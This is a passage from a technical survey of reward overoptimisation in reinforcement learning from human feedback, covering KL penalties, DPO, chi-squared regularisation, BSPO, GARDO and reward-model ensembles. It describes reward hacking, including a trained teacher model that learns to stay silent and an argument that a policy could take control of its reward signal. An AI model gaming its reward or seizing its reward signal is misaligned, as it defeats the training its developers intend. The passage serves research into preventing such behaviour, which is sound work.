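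Excessive caution can look like an improvement if a study counts only safety violations. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of GAINS that limited the influence of large errors in the critic's predictions, as is standard. This also weakened the signal from the rare success reward of 10. The robot had fewer safety violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7% because it often made too little progress.

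Methods that stay close to recorded actions also do worse when those actions are poor. In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Hao and colleagues cloned the best, middle and worst 5% of the runs in four datasets. For each clone, they trained a TD3 policy with a penalty for departing from it. Each policy did at least about as well as its clone, but the one tied to the best clone clearly beat the one tied to the worst. In a small grid world, they used data from an agent that moved away from the goal 80% of the time. With a strong penalty, the learned policy also did poorly, even though the data contained every step of the best route.

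Ma and colleagues address this by regularly replacing the reference policy with the improved one, so that the policy can change a lot through small steps. If each round is solved exactly, the new policy does at least as well as the last and never uses an action missing from the original data. In the grid worlds, this method found the best route at every penalty strength they tried. With neural networks, each round is solved only approximately and the policy can drift away from the data, so they keep a second penalty for departing from the original behaviour.

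## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Ma and colleagues penalise a robot's policy for departing from a clone of the recorded behaviour. Chatbot trainers do something similar with a copy of the language model, which they freeze before reinforcement learning starts. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

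Here x is a question, y a reply, r̂ the reward model's score, π_ref the frozen copy and β the weight of the penalty. A reply that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference does contributes log 10, or about 2.3 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

The KL divergence can't be summed over all possible replies. As Lambert explains, the training program instead samples a reply from the current policy and takes the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In this order, it heavily penalises replies that the policy often gives and the reference hardly ever does, but adds very little penalty for replies that the policy has stopped giving.

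### What the policy converges to

The objective has an exact solution. For a single question, it equals

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by e^{r̂/β} and dividing by the total Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

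Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) + r̂(y)/β = log π\*(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad reply once in every 1,000 replies, and the reward model wrongly scores that reply 10 and all others 0.

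| β | Factor e^{10/β} | Final probability of the bad reply | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 |

Even at β = 5, the policy gives the bad reply about seven times as often as the reference. Real training may take a while to reach that rate, because the policy has to produce the reply before the reward model can score it.

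A larger β also limits useful learning. Suppose half of the reference's replies to another question are good and correctly score 1, and the other half score 0. The share of good replies rises to 73% at β = 1, but only to 62% at β = 2 and 55% at β = 5. The formula treats true and false rewards alike, so raising a single β weakens the effect of both. Some methods therefore apply the penalty only to some samples, or drop it when the learned reward is already pessimistic.

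### What the penalty protects

Without some restraint, a language model can end up repeating itself, switching languages or filling its replies with special characters. Lambert lists these as typical signs of overoptimisation. The reference model very rarely writes this kind of text, so producing it incurs a large penalty.

Staying close to the reference also seems to preserve older skills. Lambert describes a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier tasks the model forgot (R² = 0.96). They measured the divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from the penalty, so the result doesn't show directly that the penalty prevents forgetting.

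The penalty does not depend on which replies people have judged. Suppose raters compared only answers to cooking questions. The reference model can also write fluent answers about medicine doses, and the policy incurs no penalty for keeping them, although the reward model's scores for them are guesses. If raters consistently preferred a style of recipe that the reference model seldom writes, the policy would be penalised for adopting it despite good evidence for it. CQL's penalty, by contrast, depends on how common an action is in the data.

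The reference model often wrote the replies that people compared, and the range of replies it produces then matches the range people judged fairly well. But a reply to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.001 will be missing from a sample of 500 about 61% of the time. When it is missing, the penalty is still finite because the reference model can produce the reply, but the reward model had no human judgement of it to train on.

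### Measuring overoptimisation

To find out when the true quality starts to fall, researchers need many judgements of the policy at different stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised the policy against a proxy while measuring its quality with the gold model.

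They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n replies from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

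where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and is back where it started at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while the gold score rose and while it fell, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

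Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no better gold scores. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result could depend strongly on the training settings. Their experiment also treats the gold model as always right, so it leaves out cases where human raters prefer an answer that only looks correct.

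Engineers who use real human feedback have no gold score to tell them when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different replies are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The average gain over the reference is then at most

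$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the probability that any given reply is a candidate answer to a new question. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain can't exceed 3.9. Allowing more than 7.6 nats doesn't raise this limit, but it does give the policy more room to exploit errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit only to about 4.4.

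Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained random errors. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

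The same pattern appeared when they reweighted the replies with the formula for π\*. But they only selected from replies already generated by the reference policy, and did not train a policy. They also used the gold score to choose the best n, which would be impossible with real users.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted person

A reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to this model without staying close to the people it imitates.

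Suppose a trusted employee never deletes customers' files, but a policy trained to imitate the employee does so with probability 0.005 because its training data can't rule it out. The KL divergence from the employee to the imitation is about 0.005. If a new policy deletes files as often as the imitation does, the divergence from the new policy to the imitation is zero, but the divergence from the new policy to the employee is infinite, because the employee never deletes files. Unlike distances, KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, so this last divergence can be very large even when the other two are small.

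The main argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's actions. It gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. Any program that predicts the person well can be changed so that it behaves the same until some event first happens, and maximises the reward from then on. The two programs make identical predictions until that event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them.

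If the change needs 20 extra bits of code, the imitator has to give the changed program about a millionth of the original's weight. A trained policy can then follow the changed program for a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it continues. The penalty is small when the reward function and the event are both simple to describe.

More data helps surprisingly little, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

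The theorem depends on an imitator that no computer can run. It shows that a high-reward policy with a small KL divergence exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. The result is a reason for concern only if near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the policy can get it by taking control of the reward signal. A KL limit smaller than the divergence added by the switch would also rule out this particular policy, but a limit that tight may allow little improvement.

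To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference. The teacher received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They first tried a fixed penalty weight, but it either failed to constrain the teacher once it had found a high-reward strategy or kept it from learning at all. They therefore built the policy network so that its total KL divergence from the reference model over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those the reference model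 also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also moved towards silence, but less successfully.

In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher, so behaviour can change completely even when the average KL per token is small.

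A policy that always does something the reference does in one conversation out of 22,026 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the policy is further from real people than from the model that imitates them, but this is a guess about the training data. The experiment also doesn't confirm every step of the theory. The theorem's policies are simple because they earn the most reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons. Giving empty replies zero reward would also have removed this particular exploit.

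Cohen and colleagues would keep KL but change the reference. They show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because only reward-maximising actions would then gain probability, even with a perfect reference. Their proposed reference, the *pessimistic imitator*, keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models estimate the probability of deleting a file at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability, much like the robots that request takeovers.

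If the set contains a correct model of the person, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a real language model, so this remedy has no experimental support.

### Preference training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the KL penalty harder to see. Rearranging the formula for π\* expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

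$$\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on pairs of a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)\right]$$

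With this method, engineers don't need a reward model or a stage of reinforcement learning, but the loss is computed only on recorded replies. As in Hejna and colleagues' method for robots, the loss stays the same if the probabilities of both replies in a comparison fall by the same factor and replies that nobody compared become more likely.

DPO overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the replies of models trained with DPO and similar methods. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of replies did not solve the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

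Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the mismatch between fixed data and a changing policy. They split the DPO loss at the start of training into a term that increases the preference for y⁺ and a squared term that resists large changes. If the replies came from the current policy, the squared term would push in the same direction as a real KL penalty. But the replies come from the reference policy, so the squared term matches a KL penalty less well as the policy moves, and it can shift probability to replies outside the data.

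Their correction multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

up to a maximum that keeps a few pairs from dominating. If the policy now gives the preferred reply twice as often as the reference and the rejected one a quarter as often, the pair has a weight of 0.5. If it gives both a tenth as often, the weight is 0.01. Ackermann and colleagues use a similar weighting for reward models.

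On a summarisation task with a weak penalty (β = 0.01), most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept improving or levelled off. Nguyen and colleagues found that the weights shrink during training, so the updates fade out, much like stopping the run early. This prevents further damage but doesn't bring back a policy that has already moved away from the data, because the part of the loss that would pull it back shrinks by the same factor.

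### A higher price for rare replies

In the example with the false reward of 10, the KL penalty fails at β = 1 because it grows only with the logarithm of the change. Making a reply 1,000 times as likely costs just three times as much per use as making it 10 times as likely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a second penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*:

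$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

When the bad reply's probability rises from 0.1% to 96%, the KL divergence is 6.4 but the chi-squared divergence is about 457. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy can multiply a reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by β. Adding the chi-squared penalty makes that factor grow only in proportion to the ratio. The table compares the KL penalty alone with the combined penalty for the same bad reply.

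| β | KL alone | KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A larger β with KL alone would also have kept the bad reply's probability low, but it would have limited useful learning more than the combined penalty does. In the earlier case where half the replies are good, the combined penalty at β = 1 raises the share of good replies to 62%, the same as KL alone at β = 2. At these settings, the bad reply has a probability of 0.9% under the combined penalty and 13% under KL alone. The combined penalty would suppress a rare reply just as strongly if it really were excellent.

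To put this into practice, Huang and colleagues change one function in the DPO loss. Writing z for π(y)/π_ref(y), their method χPO replaces log z with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clips the resulting difference between the two replies to a fixed range. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because the chi-squared penalty alone can set a reply's probability to exactly zero, and the rearrangement behind DPO then breaks down.

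Their guarantee compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π′. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the difference in true reward satisfies, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

R is the largest possible reward, V is a bound on the rewards that the policies imply, |Π| is the number of policies considered, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. J now uses the true reward instead of the learned one and has no penalty.

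C is lower when the data cover π′ better. It is 2 for a policy that always picks from the better half of the reference's replies, and 1,000 for one that always gives a reply with a reference probability of 0.001. χPO therefore needs few comparisons to compete with a well-covered policy, even if the data cover other policies badly. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy. In one constructed problem with n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks like 1/log n for every β, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. At these rates, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 halves DPO's error and cuts χPO's to a tenth.

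The guarantee assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the set of policies contains the best one under the combined penalty. The right β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. The factor e^{2R} is 7.4 when the largest reward, R, is 1, but about 485 million when R is 10. The bound would be useless for the bad reply in the example, although the calculation shows that the penalty itself works well there.

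Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising posts from Reddit. These are the win rates for the shortest and longest training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the usual setting (first row), χPO and DPO perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long. Its best result is hardly better than DPO's, so on this task it is mainly useful as protection against badly chosen settings.

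Nguyen and colleagues included χPO in their own comparison. It was the only older method that avoided overoptimisation in their summarisation test at β = 0.01. With the usual settings on general dialogue, the picture was mixed:

| Method | Win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
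| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

χPO did worse than plain DPO on two of the three measures. A stronger penalty may cost some quality when overoptimisation is mild. The judges were language models, and Nguyen and colleagues give no spread for the last two columns, where the differences are small.

### Penalising unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions

All these penalties compare what two policies do in the same state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) instead compares policies by their *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state or in each combination of state and action.

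Suppose a robot arm can reach the shelf from the front or through a narrow gap at the side, which the reference policy uses in 1% of its runs. A new policy always takes the gap and then does exactly what the reference would do there. The two policies differ only at the turn into the gap, which adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence from the reference. Over a run of 100 steps, that averages only 0.046 nats per step. Yet because of that one choice, the arm spends almost all its time in states that the reference rarely visits, and the learned reward may be wrong in every one of them.

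Conversely, two policies can move the arm's joints quite differently while carrying the mug along the same path. If the reward depends only on the mug's position, a penalty on differences in actions is positive even though those differences don't affect the reward. A penalty on differences in the mug's position would be zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a learned reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy gets. Let G_proxy and G_true be the new policy's average gains per step over the reference, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

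$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, this time without the factor of one half. The bound holds because the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference. A new policy can gain from that part only by visiting different states or taking different actions, and χ² limits how much.

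With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.125 if χ² is 0.25. If χ² is 1, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. For the arm that always takes the gap, χ² is about 99, and the bound is too low to be useful at any realistic proxy gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalising the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the learned and reference policies prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. They tested this in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in language-model training.

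The method is harder to apply than a KL penalty. A policy network directly outputs the probability of each action, but engineers have to use sample runs to estimate how likely the policy is to reach a given state. That estimate, too, can be wrong in rarely visited states. The correlation r is also unknown without the true reward, so engineers can't use the bound to set the size of the penalty. For a chatbot whose whole reply counts as one action, the policy has no influence on which questions people ask. The occupancy measure then contains the same information as the distribution of replies, so the method differs from a KL penalty only in using chi-squared divergence, much as χPO does.

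## Applying caution only where the learned reward is unreliable

A KL penalty treats accurate and mistaken scores alike. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two replies once in every 1,000 answers, and the reward model scores both 5 and everything else 0. Raters saw many replies like the first and liked them, so its score is accurate. Nobody judged anything like the second, which is worthless. The formula for the best policy gives these probabilities:

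| Training | Good rare reply | Bad rare reply |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight 1 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| KL weight 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| KL weight 1, bad reply's score lowered to −15 | 12.9% | almost 0% |

With a weight of 1, the policy gives the bad reply over a hundred times as often as the reference does. Doubling the weight holds back the good reply as much as the bad one. Only the training method in the last row treats the two replies differently, because it lowers the score that has no evidence behind it and leaves the other unchanged.

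He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured how much a uniform penalty slows learning. They trained an image generator to draw the requested number of objects, from one to nine, and then tested it on ten. Without a penalty, it drew the right number in 77% of cases on the trained task and 28% of cases when asked for ten. With a KL weight of 0.04 and the same number of training steps, those figures were 41% and 9%. The original model could hardly ever draw ten objects, so a policy that stays close to it can't learn to do so quickly.

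A selective method avoids this drawback if it can identify where the learned reward is reliable. The methods below estimate that reliability in quite different ways.

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

*Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization*, or BSPO, is Dai and colleagues' method for chatbots. It estimates which tokens occur at each point in the replies that the reward model learned from. Let p_D(a|s) be the probability that token a follows the text s in those replies. BSPO replaces the critic's usual update with

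$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } p_D(a\mid s) > 0\\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad Q_{\min} = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_min is the lowest reward for any step, so Q_min is the lowest total reward that any reply could earn.

Suppose the policy is halfway through a reply about the carpet, and it continues with a supported token 90% of the time and an unsupported one 10% of the time. The supported token leads to replies that score 2, while the unsupported token leads to replies that the reward model scores 6 but that are worth only 1. Ignoring discounting, the average value at this point is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. The unsupported token's value is well above that average, so ordinary training makes the token more likely. If BSPO sets that value to −15, the average drops to 0.3. The supported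 token is now the better choice, and the policy learns to avoid the unsupported one.

The low value also lowers the values of earlier tokens until the policy stops picking the unsupported token. While the policy still picks it 10% of the time, everything that leads to this point is valued at 0.3 instead of 2. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, BSPO gives those tokens exactly the values that ordinary training would. They also prove that, with exact values and exact updates, the policy keeps improving until it is the best of all the policies that use only supported tokens, which a KL penalty does not guarantee.

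A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so BSPO needs a threshold for deciding which tokens are unsupported. Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers. They train the network to predict the raters' preferences and also the next token in the same replies, giving the second objective a weight of 0.01. BSPO treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001, and trains the critic to assign a value of −15 to the text ending in that token. This adds hardly any computation.

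The exact settings matter little within a sensible range. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked about equally well. Learning was slower at 10⁻³, which probably excludes some good tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, which probably admits some bad ones. When the lowest reward was −10, floor values from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

The case for this test of support is that the reward model is more accurate on supported replies than on unsupported ones. In one training run, its accuracy was 75.9% on supported replies and 58.1% on unsupported ones. In two repeats with different random seeds, the figures were 71.6% and 62.3%, and 74.8% and 59.0%. The gap is therefore real, but its size varies from about 9 to 18 percentage points.

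Because BSPO checks one token at a time, it can miss a reply that is rare as a whole. A reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 0.001, like the rare replies in the first example. Each token is far above the threshold, so BSPO would accept the reward model's score for the reply. The method detects words that are unlikely in their context, but it doesn't detect when likely words combine into a claim that nobody judged.

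BSPO could also fail on unfamiliar questions. The network learned to predict fluent text before it was trained on any ratings, so it may do so confidently even on topics that raters never saw. BSPO could then treat those answers as supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may not be able to score any reply reliably when a question is outside its data, and they leave this problem to future work.

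### BSPO against a KL penalty and ensembles

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters in place of human raters, much as Gao and colleagues did. It labelled 30,000 comparisons, which they used to train reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against each reward model.

With all three reward models, BSPO's learned and gold rewards both kept rising, and it finished with the highest gold reward of any method. Most of the others overoptimised, including PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), with and without a KL penalty, and two methods that used four reward models each. BSPO's replies contained few unsupported tokens throughout, unlike those of the methods that overoptimised.

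Dai and colleagues also tried several weights for the KL penalty. With the penalty, the gold score rose reliably only while the policy stayed near the reference. BSPO's gold score was still rising at KL distances where the penalised policies had already got worse. The region near the reference evidently only partly overlaps with the region where the reward model is accurate. BSPO's published algorithm also includes a KL term, so engineers can combine its method with a KL penalty.

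Another test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained policy to the original chatbot.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO was still improving in the second half. This test is the closest Dai and colleagues come to human judgement, but it did not include a KL-penalised policy, so they compared BSPO with this usual remedy only by gold-model score. Gold models are also more consistent than people. When the team added errors to 15% of the reward model's training labels, every method did worse, although BSPO still did best.

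### Penalising only the most suspicious images

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues for training models that generate images from a written prompt, keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about a tenth of the samples. The model generates 24 images for each prompt, and training makes the images that score above the group's average more likely. One reward comes from a program that checks only whether the image contains the requested words, and another from a program that checks only the number, colour and position of objects. A model trained on the first reward alone produced legible words on noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

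To find images whose reward looks too good, GARDO uses two extra reward models. One rates aesthetic quality, and the other, ImageReward, learned from human preferences. For each scorer, let w(x) be the share of the other images in the batch that x beats. The uncertainty of an image is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{reward}}(x) - \frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)}{2}$$

Suppose two images both beat 90% of the batch on legible text. The first beats only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, an average of 25%, so its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The second beats 85% and 75%, so its uncertainty is 0.10. Only images in the top tenth by uncertainty are penalised, so if just one of these two is penalised, it is the first. An image that ranks higher on the extra models than on the main reward has negative uncertainty and is not penalised, which is reasonable because training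 exploits scores that are too high rather than too low.

The share of penalised images starts at 10%. GARDO raises it by a tenth of its value when the batch's average uncertainty U exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and lowers it when the average falls below them all. But this average hardly measures disagreement between the scorers. In any batch without ties, every scorer has the same average win rate, just under one half, so the average of U is zero however much the scorers disagree. It changes only when images tie, which happens often with rule-based rewards. He et al. don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula and fits their observation that the share stayed near 10% throughout.

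GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy after 100 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence exceeds a small limit. Ma and colleagues do something similar for robots, but keep a second penalty tied to the original behaviour. GARDO has no such penalty, so it limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move in total. GARDO's final component gives extra credit to above-average images that look different from the rest of their group.

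The table shows results for the object task after 2,000 steps. GARDO did not use PickScore or HPSv3, which are scorers trained on human preferences. He and colleagues also report the two extra models' scores as "unseen" measures, but GARDO had already used those models to determine which images to penalise.

| Method | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
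| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image (weight 0.01) | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the credit for variety | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned the task as well as the unpenalised model and lost much less image quality. It still lost some, since both preference scores ended below the original model's. The uniform penalty kept both scores above the original model's, but its task score was much lower. GARDO looks like a better compromise between task score and image quality here. A good part of the improvement comes from the credit for variety, which is unrelated to detecting unreliable rewards.

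With a different training algorithm (DiffusionNFT), GARDO reached a task score of 0.95 after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 for the uniform penalty. Its HPSv3 score was also higher, at 12.17 compared with 11.51.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the uncertainty measure. GARDO without the credit for variety differs from uniform KL training in the penalty weight, the number of images penalised, how it chooses them, and its moving reference. Penalising a random tenth of the images instead would show whether choosing them by uncertainty matters, but He and colleagues report no such run.

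GARDO's gate is hard, meaning that an image incurs either the full penalty or none, whereas OHP-RL's gate can take any value in between. Researchers have also gated the supervision a model receives from a teacher model. ComputerSD, a 2026 method of this kind, lost 4.6 points with a hard gate. Unlike human supervisors, whose advice is often missing, a teacher model can usually give advice in any state the student reaches, so its gate mainly has to detect bad advice.

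### When several reward models disagree

Engineers can also train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting points, and lower the reward where the models' scores disagree.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula for doing this. They imagine an opponent who can give some models more weight than others to make the reward as low as possible. The opponent pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights Q and the original ones p:

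$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The best choice for the opponent is to multiply each model's weight by e^{−r/β} and rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it gives the *effective reward*

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

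Suppose two models score a reply 4 and 0. With β = 4, the opponent puts 27% of the weight on the first model and 73% on the second. The weighted average is 1.08 and the opponent's penalty for changing the weights is 0.44, so the effective reward is 1.52. With β = 1, the same change in weights carries a smaller penalty, so the opponent puts 98% of the weight on the second model and the effective reward falls to 0.68.

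| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean of 2, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum of 0. Two common rules, averaging the models' scores and taking the lowest, are thus the extremes of the same formula. A third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It matches the formula exactly if the possible rewards follow a bell curve and the multiple is 1/(2β). For other distributions it can be far too pessimistic. Here, at β = 0.5, it gives −2, which is lower than either model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much beyond the mean and variance from a few scores.

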